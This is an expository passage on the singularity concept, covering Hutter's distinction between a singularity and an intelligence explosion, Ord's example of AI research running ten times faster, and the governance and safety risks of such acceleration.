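Hutter avoids this problem and stays precise by using two terms. He reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time, and uses "intelligence explosion" for rapid growth far beyond the human level. He also asks who would notice an infinite increase in speed. If everything in a simulated society sped up equally, including the clocks, the inhabitants would notice no difference. People outside would soon be unable to follow events and might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Infinite speed would therefore not guarantee that anyone experienced an intelligence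 explosion.

### A tenfold speed-up without any infinity

A forecast can be exact without predicting that any variable becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of AI research that follows the same path as it would with only human researchers, but ten times as fast. If A(t) is AI capability at time t on the human path, capability on the faster path is A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, so if the human path has no singular date, neither does the faster one. Capability that would have doubled every year doubles about every five weeks, and capability that would have levelled off after 50 years levels off after five.

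Ord thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion. Each year would contain a decade of progress, but safety research, decisions within companies and society's responses might not speed up to match. A law that took two years to pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of AI progress. Each new model could also be a much larger advance on the last, leaving fewer chances to learn from the harm done by less capable systems. A company's three-month lead over its rival would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which could make the lead permanent.

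*Rebooting the Singularity* similarly distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and that the arguments for it are better and the objections to it less convincing.
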